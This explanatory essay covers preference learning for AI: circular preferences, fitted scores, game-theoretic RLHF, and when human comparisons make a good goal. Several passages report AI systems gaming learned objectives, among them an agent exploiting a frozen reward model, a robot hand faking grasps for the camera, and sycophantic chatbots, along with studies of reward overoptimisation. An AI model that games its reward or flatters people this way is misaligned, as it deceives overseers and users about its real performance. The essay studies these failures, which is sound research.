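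## What should the planner aim at when comparisons conflict?

Suppose people prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores fit these answers, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Whichever plan the planner chooses, people would rather have another one. Such cycles violate transitivity, one of the axioms behind utility functions, but they can appear in one person's choices or when a developer pools answers from people who disagree.

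### One person's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) tried to produce circular preferences by offering Harvard undergraduates pairs of bets from a set of five. Bet a gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later bet raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so bet e gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average payoff rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the chance hard to see. Tversky expected some students to ignore those differences between neighbouring bets and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e.

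Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and gave each of them every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. If the bet a student chose more often is taken as the one they preferred, six of the eight had circular preferences. By Tversky's test, chance was an unlikely explanation for five of them. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

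In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected students who seemed likely to make circular choices. Their choices were circular in 31% of all sets of three applicants, compared with about 20% expected if their underlying preferences had been transitive. One student who saw that his choices were circular said he must have made a mistake. After hearing about the rule of ignoring small differences, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

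Someone who scores each option separately can't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But Tversky argues that people often compare two options one feature at a time and then add up the advantages, especially if they see the features side by side. He proved that with three or more features, this method guarantees transitive choices only if each difference counts in exact proportion to its size. Ignoring small differences breaks that condition. Comparing options side by side protects people's answers from shifting standards, but it also makes such cycles possible.

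### Circles from consistent choices

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) think there is only weak evidence that one person's preferences form circles. They imagine a student who repeatedly lets his adviser choose between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always chooses the place nearer to where she taught that day. She teaches in three buildings, and each puts the meeting places in a different order of distance, so her total choices form a circle even though each one follows a consistent order.

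A mixture of consistent orders can't produce every pattern. For any three options, it requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser's choices just satisfy this, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against such limits, only one of his eight students exceeded them by more than chance could easily explain, and it wasn't the student who chose a over e only 15% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using prizes adjusted for inflation. Again only one person exceeded the limits significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce. A Bayesian reanalysis by other researchers favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't consider this explanation.

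This may mean that Tversky's students weren't irrational, but it doesn't give a planner a score to maximise. The adviser's choices still form a circle when pooled, so the planner needs to know where she is teaching. It can then fit a separate score for each building. So a circle in one person's answers is a reason to look for a missing fact about the situation. With Tversky's bets, printing the chances as numbers might also help.

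### Several people who disagree

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for groups in 1785. Suppose three housemates rank a robot's plans for the evening:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Of the three housemates, Ann and Cleo prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. None of the housemates is confused or careless, and asking them again will produce the same cycle.

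Developers of language models usually pool answers from many people. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes both pooled human judgements and language models' judgements as routinely intransitive. A single judge with several criteria can also resemble a divided group. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats five qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and correctness, as five separate annotators, then checks whether the combined preferences form cycles.

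### What a fitted score does with a circle

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 80%. If they compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A and 0.41 for both B and C.

| Pair | People's choices | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 80% | 60% |

Every prediction is 20 points too low, but the averages are right. A wins 40% of all its comparisons, while B and C each win 55%, and the fitted scores predict exactly these averages, which no longer show the circle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that with unlimited data, the fitted scores always reproduce each option's average win rate against the options in the sample, even if they get individual pairs wrong.

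As with the kitchen robot's contradictory answers, the fitted scores depend on which pairs people compare most often. When preferences form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, this can decide which plan wins. Plan A gets the highest score if nobody compares C with A, plan B if nobody compares A with B, and plan C if nobody compares B with C. A developer who chose the pairs for convenience would then unknowingly determine the winning plan.

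Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts how often people will prefer the first. With enough data it would learn the 60%, 70% and 80% in the table, regardless of how often each pair came up. But a planner can't maximise a list of pairwise percentages, so it needs another definition of the best choice.

### Turning comparisons into a game

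In the essay that argued against absolute ratings, Christiano proposed treating each comparison as the payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player names a plan without knowing the other's choice. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's plan, minus the share who prefer the opponent's. If 60% of people prefer plan A and 40% prefer plan B, a player who names A against B earns 0.2.

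| First player's plan | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

A player who always names the same plan will lose to an opponent who expects it, as in rock-paper-scissors. The remedy is to choose at random, naming A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent can't exploit this mixture if every plan earns zero against it:

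A: 0.2b − 0.6c = 0

B: 0.4c − 0.2a = 0

C: 0.6a − 0.4b = 0.

The first equation gives b = 3c and the second gives a = 2c. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. Substituting them back confirms the result:

- A earns 0.2 × 1/2 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.
- B earns 0.4 × 1/6 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067 − 0.067 = 0.
- C earns 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

The planner aims to play the equilibrium, which here means choosing A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. If both players use this mixture, neither can gain by changing. B gets the highest probability because C's large win over A gives players a reason to choose C, and B beats C.

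A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time. The term is used in research on dueling bandits, in which a program learns by repeatedly picking two options and seeing which wins. Wang, Liu and Jin adopt it as the goal where no utility function fits people's preferences, and trace the idea to work from 1965. A theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that one always exists. If a single plan beats every other, that plan is the von Neumann winner.

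### Learning by playing against oneself

Christiano pointed out that one system can play both sides. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this works and turn it into a simple procedure. The agent makes several attempts at a task, a person or a model compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others it beats. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning program can then train the agent on those rewards.

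The rewards change as the agent's policy changes. If it starts by choosing A, B and C equally often, B and C win more often than A does, so it chooses them more. As C becomes common, B does better, and as B becomes common, A does better. The agent may keep cycling among the three indefinitely. Swamy and colleagues' proof is therefore about the average of all the agent's policies during training, which approaches the von Neumann winner even if the latest policy doesn't.

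Storing many old versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues avoid this by having the model play against a blend of itself and the original model, with the usual penalty for changing too much. They prove that in a simplified setting the latest version itself approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, and that its distance from that equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

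### Is the equilibrium a sensible goal?

Christiano accepts the equilibrium because no plan in it can be reliably improved on. For any plan x that the equilibrium sometimes chooses and any alternative y, there is some plausible third plan against which x does better than y. For example, people clearly prefer C to A, but A does better than C against B, so C isn't an improvement on A in every respect. He thinks this is roughly enough for him to be happy with an AI system's behaviour, even if the comparisons show only which option is better and not by how much.

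He thinks the equilibrium is the only answer that could be sensible if preferences come as comparisons, but he isn't sure that it is sensible. In the example, the planner chooses C one time in six, although 70% of people would rather have B. A random mixture gives everyone a turn when a decision comes up every evening, such as which housemate's favourite dinner to cook, but it is harder to defend for a decision made once, such as whether to knock down a wall.

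Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the equilibrium is too pessimistic because it protects the planner against an opponent who picks the worst possible comparison, and someone asking a chatbot for a recipe isn't an opponent. They instead propose a process that starts from one answer and repeatedly moves to another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. The planner then aims to choose each answer as often as the process visits it in the long run.

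The game also rewards winning often rather than winning by a lot, even when true scores exist. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose a model can either give the middle answer every time or give the best answer a third of the time and the worst answer otherwise. The gamble has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69. But people would choose the middle answer over the gamble's result 50.5% of the time, so the game favours the middle answer. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences perfectly. Maximizing the average score and winning the most comparisons lead to different choices here because the model can't give the best answer every time.

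### Does the game beat a fitted score in practice?

Swamy and colleagues tested their method on small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. In one test, they combined three groups whose preferences over three options were each consistent but formed a cycle when combined. Playing the game led almost exactly to the von Neumann winner, while an agent with a reward model usually settled on a single option. The game also worked at least as well as a reward model on robot tasks where a true reward determined every comparison. When they randomly reversed some answers, the game did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out mistakes across many comparisons, and their version of the game didn't use one.

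Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries. PaLM 2 preferred their best game-trained model to one trained on a fitted score 59.8% of the time. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats this figure, but it comes from the best of 12 variants, and seven of the others lost to the fitted-score model. The worst, which always played against the original model instead of a changing opponent, won only 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues write that they aren't trying to show either approach is superior, partly because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The test also measures wins, which is what the game optimises, and it doesn't show whether people's preferences about summaries were ever circular.

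In later work, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* changes the game so that one player moves first and the other responds, and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) uses more than two players. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of people's preferences that follows an order from the part that forms cycles. These methods still need an accurate model of what people prefer. Munos and colleagues hoped that optimising preferences directly might stop a model from finding answers that score well without being good, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* reports that preference models are still vulnerable to this.

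A single score may be good enough if circles are rare or small. Regenwetter and colleagues' results suggest that few individuals have stable circular preferences. Koriyama and Liang prove that the game and the fitted score lead to nearly the same language model if people's preferences are close to differences between scores. In their analysis, the first round of training towards the equilibrium approximately matches training on each answer's average margin over the others, and circles begin to matter only in the second round. A score also takes less computation to use, because a reward model can judge one answer alone, while a preference model needs at least two.

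It therefore makes sense to measure the circles before building a game, by having people compare every pair in some sets of three answers. If the mismatches with the fitted scores are about as large as chance would produce, the developer loses little by using a fitted score. If they are much larger, the developer can look for a missing fact, such as which group of users each answer came from, and build the game if the circles remain.

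### A mild majority and a minority with more at stake

Pooling can also go wrong when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose a chatbot can answer a recipe question briefly or add a warning about nuts. Of 100 users, 70 slightly prefer the brief answer, which is worth 1 more to them. The other 30 have allergies, and the warning is worth 10 more to them. If nobody makes mistakes, the brief answer wins 70% of comparisons and gets the higher fitted score. Yet it gives users an average benefit of only 0.7, while the warning gives them 3.0. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, use the term "distortion" for the ratio of the best possible average to the one achieved, which is about 4.3 here.

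Mistakes help a little, because people with weak preferences make more of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 70 users would choose the brief answer only 73% of the time, while the 30 would almost never choose it. The brief answer would still win 51% of comparisons. Raising the minority's stake from 10 to 100 wouldn't change this, because those users already choose the warning nearly every time.

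The game doesn't solve this problem either. With only two answers, the von Neumann winner is whichever one the majority prefers, so the chatbot would never give the warning. Swamy and colleagues worry that if two groups of equal size want different things, a small error in a reward model will lead the planner to serve only one of them. But the same small error in a preference model would also lead the game to serve only one group.

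The game does divide its choices among the answers when three groups' combined preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe an example with three answers, where each group has a definite view about only one pair. If one group is slightly smaller than the other two, a planner that maximises a fitted score always gives the same answer. If that group becomes slightly larger than the others, the planner switches entirely to another answer. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases. This treats the groups more evenly, but the shares still depend on how many people hold each view and don't reflect how much they care about it.

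To give the minority's stakes more weight, the developer has to measure how strong people's preferences are and compare them across people. Whitfill and Slocum's correction for labellers' different scales in effect assumes that everyone has equally strong preferences overall. No number of comparisons would show that this assumption is true, though someone could defend it as fair.

The chatbot can often avoid the conflict by asking whether users have allergies and fitting separate scores for those who do. A robot setting the temperature of a shared kitchen can't give each housemate a different result, so someone has to decide how much each person's preferences should count.

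## When are preferences a good way to specify a goal?

Preferences are a good way to specify a goal if people can recognise a good outcome but can't define it or produce it themselves. They also need to see everything that matters about an outcome, and to keep judging as the planner's behaviour changes. Otherwise the planner can learn the wrong goal even if people answer sincerely and carefully.

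### Recognising what you can't produce

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the general case for learning an objective from people's judgements. It assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If both hold, people can train an agent to do things they can't do themselves.

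With human comparisons, people teach the reward model what to achieve, and the agent works out how to achieve it. This matters most when nobody knows the best method. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo turned a game in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended or demonstrated, though anyone who knows the rules can tell who won. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about robots whose bodies are so unlike a person's that nobody could show them what to do.

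A later essay by Leike, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives everyday examples. Shoppers can tell which of two phones is nicer to hold, though they couldn't build either. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, spend about 12 hours in total on a paper that took more than 1,000 hours to write, and two committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time, so the reviewers do somewhat better than chance with about a hundredth of the effort it took to write the paper.

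Judging a result is sometimes harder than producing it. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. People who buy food supplements can't check what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, and Leike notes that low-quality products often flood markets like this. A planner that learned from those buyers' choices would probably learn to improve the packaging rather than the supplements.

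These arguments support asking people to judge outcomes, but they don't favour comparisons over scores, since someone who can recognise a good backflip can also rate it out of ten. The reasons to prefer comparisons are narrower and concern noise, shifting standards and time. Leike and colleagues add that people are generally poor at training agents by giving numerical rewards, partly because the rewards they give depend on how well the agent is currently doing.

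### Correcting the goal during training

People who compare an agent's behaviour during training can respond to what it does, whereas a designer who writes an objective in advance has to predict what the agent will do.

Without later comparisons to correct it, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent ended up rallying endlessly. A program had computed the early comparisons from the game's true score, so human error didn't cause this. Anyone watching the rally could have corrected the agent by preferring clips in which it won a point.

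Leike and colleagues describe a worse failure in another Atari experiment. Researchers trained a reward model, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues think the agent's ability to exploit errors in the reward model may be the greatest weakness of their approach. They recommend collecting judgements throughout training, so that people can spot an exploit and rate it lower.

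This remedy works only if the first mistake is tolerable. A simulated game can start again, but a cooking robot mustn't use a poisonous ingredient even once. For outcomes that harmful, people would have to compare simulations or descriptions of them before the robot acts.

### People judge what they can see

In one of OpenAI's experiments, people tried to train a simulated robot to grasp an object by choosing the video clips that looked most like grasping. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

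Christiano and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their robot benchmarks. The standard reward for those tasks includes a penalty for large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). A viewer can't see torque in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. That is reasonable in a simulation, but a real robot trained without the penalty might wear out its motors.

People can easily tell whether a language model's answer is pleasant, but often not whether it is right. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering AI system, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. They chose the flattering system 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no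 more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Human comparisons seem to encourage flattery in some situations, but not everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of comparisons, including one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

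Length is similarly ambiguous. It probably helped answers to win the lawyers' comparisons, but a longer legal answer may also cover more.

Human scores would have most of the same problems. Someone who rated clips of the robot hand one at a time would have been fooled too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how people judged the quality of responses and how much they trusted the system, and reports a clear preference for unconditional validation. Comparing does add a risk, since style may stand out more when responses are side by side, as the tests of model judges with assertive rewriting suggested.

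The usual reply is to help people notice more in the work they are judging. Leike and colleagues propose training assistants on simpler tasks and using them to help people judge harder ones. To judge a novel written by an AI system, for example, a person could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. There is some evidence that this kind of help works. In one experiment described in Leike's essay, people found 50% more flaws with a language model's critiques than without them.

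But if nobody thinks to check some aspect of the novel, the planner can neglect it. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate as each generation helps train the next. According to the essay, people may also find a deliberately hidden flaw, such as a backdoor in computer code, much harder to spot than an accidental one.

### Optimising a learned objective too hard

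Even a perfect judge can't prevent every failure, because the planner optimises a model of the judge's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation increases. Instead of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, treating its scores as the truth and having it label 100,000 pairs of answers without error. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

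At first the true score rose. Then it levelled off and fell, even though the smaller reward model's score was still rising. For best-of-N selection, the true gain followed

gain = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, the formula for the true score was d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model and measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

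If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gains 0.74, and picking the best of 147 gains 1.00. Picking the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, even though the reward model rates that answer highest. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it fitted well when they tested it on values up to 60,000.

Simple random error can't explain the fall in true score. Suppose the predicted score were the true score plus independent bell-curve noise, with equal variance in each. Each extra point of predicted score would then bring half a point of true score on average. Further optimisation would raise the average true score more slowly than the predicted score, but would not lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward model's errors must have some other pattern. For example, the reward model might greatly overrate a few unusual answers that a planner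 finds only by searching hard.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. The usual penalty for changing the language model too much worked no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on the experiment's settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that over-optimisation still occurs in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

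More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a planner can gain from a given number of comparisons. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the planner may use. They liken the planner's task to picking the largest of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, while the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. The formula also suggests when to stop. K should grow in step with ln M, because a planner that goes further risks exploiting errors that the comparisons can't reveal.

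Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between M = 600 and M = 300,000 comparisons, again treating a large reward model's scores as the true scores. The planner's best true score rose with √ln M as predicted, although ln M fitted nearly as well in some tests. If the gain is exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

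Scores from people would have the same limit as comparisons. The proof that M comparisons can support only a limited gain depends on how many answers the judges have seen, so it would still hold if they had scored each of those answers exactly. The proof assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about the others, which is too pessimistic for real reward models. But any objective learned from a sample can be wrong about anything outside it. Having a person score every candidate would eliminate the reward model's errors, but the planner could still find answers that exploit the person's errors.

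In both studies, the comparisons stayed the same while the planner optimised. The results therefore show how far a planner can optimise using old comparisons, but they don't test whether collecting new ones as its behaviour changes would help.

### Do choices express values?

Preferences might be the wrong target even if a planner could satisfy them perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty. A comparison records which option someone preferred but not why. If someone prefers a short, blunt answer to a long, tactful one, they may value brevity or frankness. A reward model trained on that comparison could learn to reward either, which matters when it has to score a long, blunt answer.

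Experiments on second-hand goods and bets support part of this argument, because people's preferences changed with the way researchers asked about them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always weigh their values against each other. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two options and still not consider them equally good. A reward model has to score one option higher or score both the same, and either result would misrepresent the person's view.

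*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a superficial taste. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow what people aspire to on reflection, such as accuracy over flattery.

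Perhaps the best reply comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves, who point out that labellers rarely report what they personally want. They usually judge which response better meets a standard, such as following the instructions. A machine can then learn the standard from their choices. On this view, developers can keep using comparisons but should think harder about the question they ask labellers. "Which answer would a good doctor give?" and "Which answer do you like?" could produce different reward models from the same pairs of answers.

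They also accept a single score for narrow tasks in which people are content to trade off their values, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The kitchen robot qualifies as long as it only does kitchen work, but a general assistant that advises someone about emigrating does not.

Another reply is to aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had time to reflect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learn something, but not when their values change or when they have adapted to bad circumstances.

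Preferences are hardest to use as a goal when the system can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction helps to create preferences, so a system could satisfy people by shaping their wishes instead of respecting them. Measuring satisfaction wouldn't reveal which it had done. Hiring labellers who aren't regular users of the system should reduce the risk, but a product that learns from its own users' choices lacks this protection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes in values from manipulation.

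### Other ways to convey a goal

People can also convey a goal by showing, describing or testing for what they want.

| Method | What people have to supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Judgements of outcomes | Anything the judge can't see |
| Demonstrations | Someone who can do the task | Results better than the demonstrator's |
| Written principles | Wording, and someone to interpret it | Cases the wording leaves unclear |
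| Rubrics | Criteria, and a judge to score each one | Qualities nobody listed |
| Automatic checks | An exact test of success | Anything outside the test |

Demonstrating a task takes more skill than comparing attempts at it, and Leike and colleagues note that agents trained on demonstrations don't usually become much better than people. But demonstrations are a good way to start, because an untrained agent's attempts may all be too poor for comparisons to teach it much. The two methods work well together. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, every language model first learned from answers people wrote and was only then optimised against a reward model.

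Written principles can include the reasons that comparisons leave out. In January 2026 Anthropic published "Claude's new constitution", which it uses to train Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but has firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In constitutional AI, an earlier method, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, then trains on the revisions.

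Principles can guide comparisons rather than replace them, by telling judges what "better" means. OpenAI gave the people who ranked answers for InstructGPT pages of guidance on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Comparisons can then settle cases that the guidance leaves open, such as how much detail is helpful. Lambert warns that outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour reflects the guidance, because companies rarely publish the data that connects the two.

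**Rubrics** did worse than direct comparisons when lawyers judged legal answers, but they can be a useful supplement. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a checklist of what made the preferred answer better than the rejected one in each pair. During training, a second model scored how well the language model's reasoning covered the checklist, and the language model received a bonus for good reasoning on top of the ordinary reward for its final answer. To avoid rewarding the same quality twice, the bonus counted only the part of the checklist score that the answer's own reward didn't predict.

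Liu and colleagues tried this on five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Against the same models trained without the checklist, the new versions' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 8 to 11 percentage points on average. Against models trained by direct preference optimisation, the margin was 9 to 16 points. GPT-4.1 made all these comparisons, so the results don't show whether people would agree.

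Automatic checks are a better choice than human comparisons when success can be defined exactly. A program can run tests on computer code, and a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof. Fatigue and flattery don't affect the results. Liu and colleagues describe training on such checks as a central approach for reasoning models in mathematics and coding.

A program can also produce comparisons without a human judge. If an instruction asks for an answer in lowercase, the program can check which of two answers is in lowercase and label it as preferred. Lambert reports that in narrow domains like this, pairs built automatically can work better than pairs judged for quality.

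A program can pass every test and still be impossible for anyone but its author to maintain, and a valid proof is of little use if it proves a different theorem from the one intended. Developers could use tests to reject code that doesn't work, then ask people to compare the programs that pass.

### Treating every kind of feedback as evidence

Combining methods raises the question of how much weight each should get. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, answer it by treating all feedback as evidence about one hidden reward function. Whatever people do to guide a robot, they are choosing from a set of options, and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour. The chance of a choice is proportional to

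exp(β × r),

where r is the reward of the corresponding behaviour and β measures how reliably people choose well. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A person comparing two behaviours chooses only between those two, whereas a person giving a demonstration chooses from everything they could have done. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a rug or going around it. If both paths end at the goal, the person's choice between them shows what they think about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because they could have led it elsewhere.

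An instruction in words corresponds to all the behaviours that would satisfy it. Even a reward function that a designer writes by hand is only evidence of what the designer wants, because the designer chose it for the behaviour it was likely to produce. A robot rewarded for clearing the table can therefore infer that the designer probably didn't want it to sweep the plates onto the floor.

Switching a robot off is also a choice, so the robot can combine this feedback with comparisons without a separate rule. Suppose a robot is about to sweep the plates off a table, and assigns equal probability to its owner caring about the plates or not. Stopping is worth 0 either way, while sweeping is worth −2 if the owner cares and +1 if not. With β = 1, an owner who cares would press the off switch 88% of the time, and one who doesn't would press it 27% of the time. If the owner presses it, the robot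 should raise its estimate that the owner cares to 77%. If the owner later compares the same two outcomes and chooses stopping, the estimate rises to 91%.

The calculation can go wrong if the robot misunderstands the options. The owner may have switched the robot off because the noise was waking a baby, in which case the choice is not evidence about plates. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any feedback whose options the robot has to infer. An ordinary comparison avoids this risk because the robot knows which two options the person saw.

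The approach also assumes that a single hidden reward function exists, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute. If people write a rule against flattery but keep choosing flattering answers, Jeon and colleagues' formula would average the rule and the choices into one estimate of what people want. A developer who suspects that the two express different values would do better to show people the conflict and ask which should take priority.
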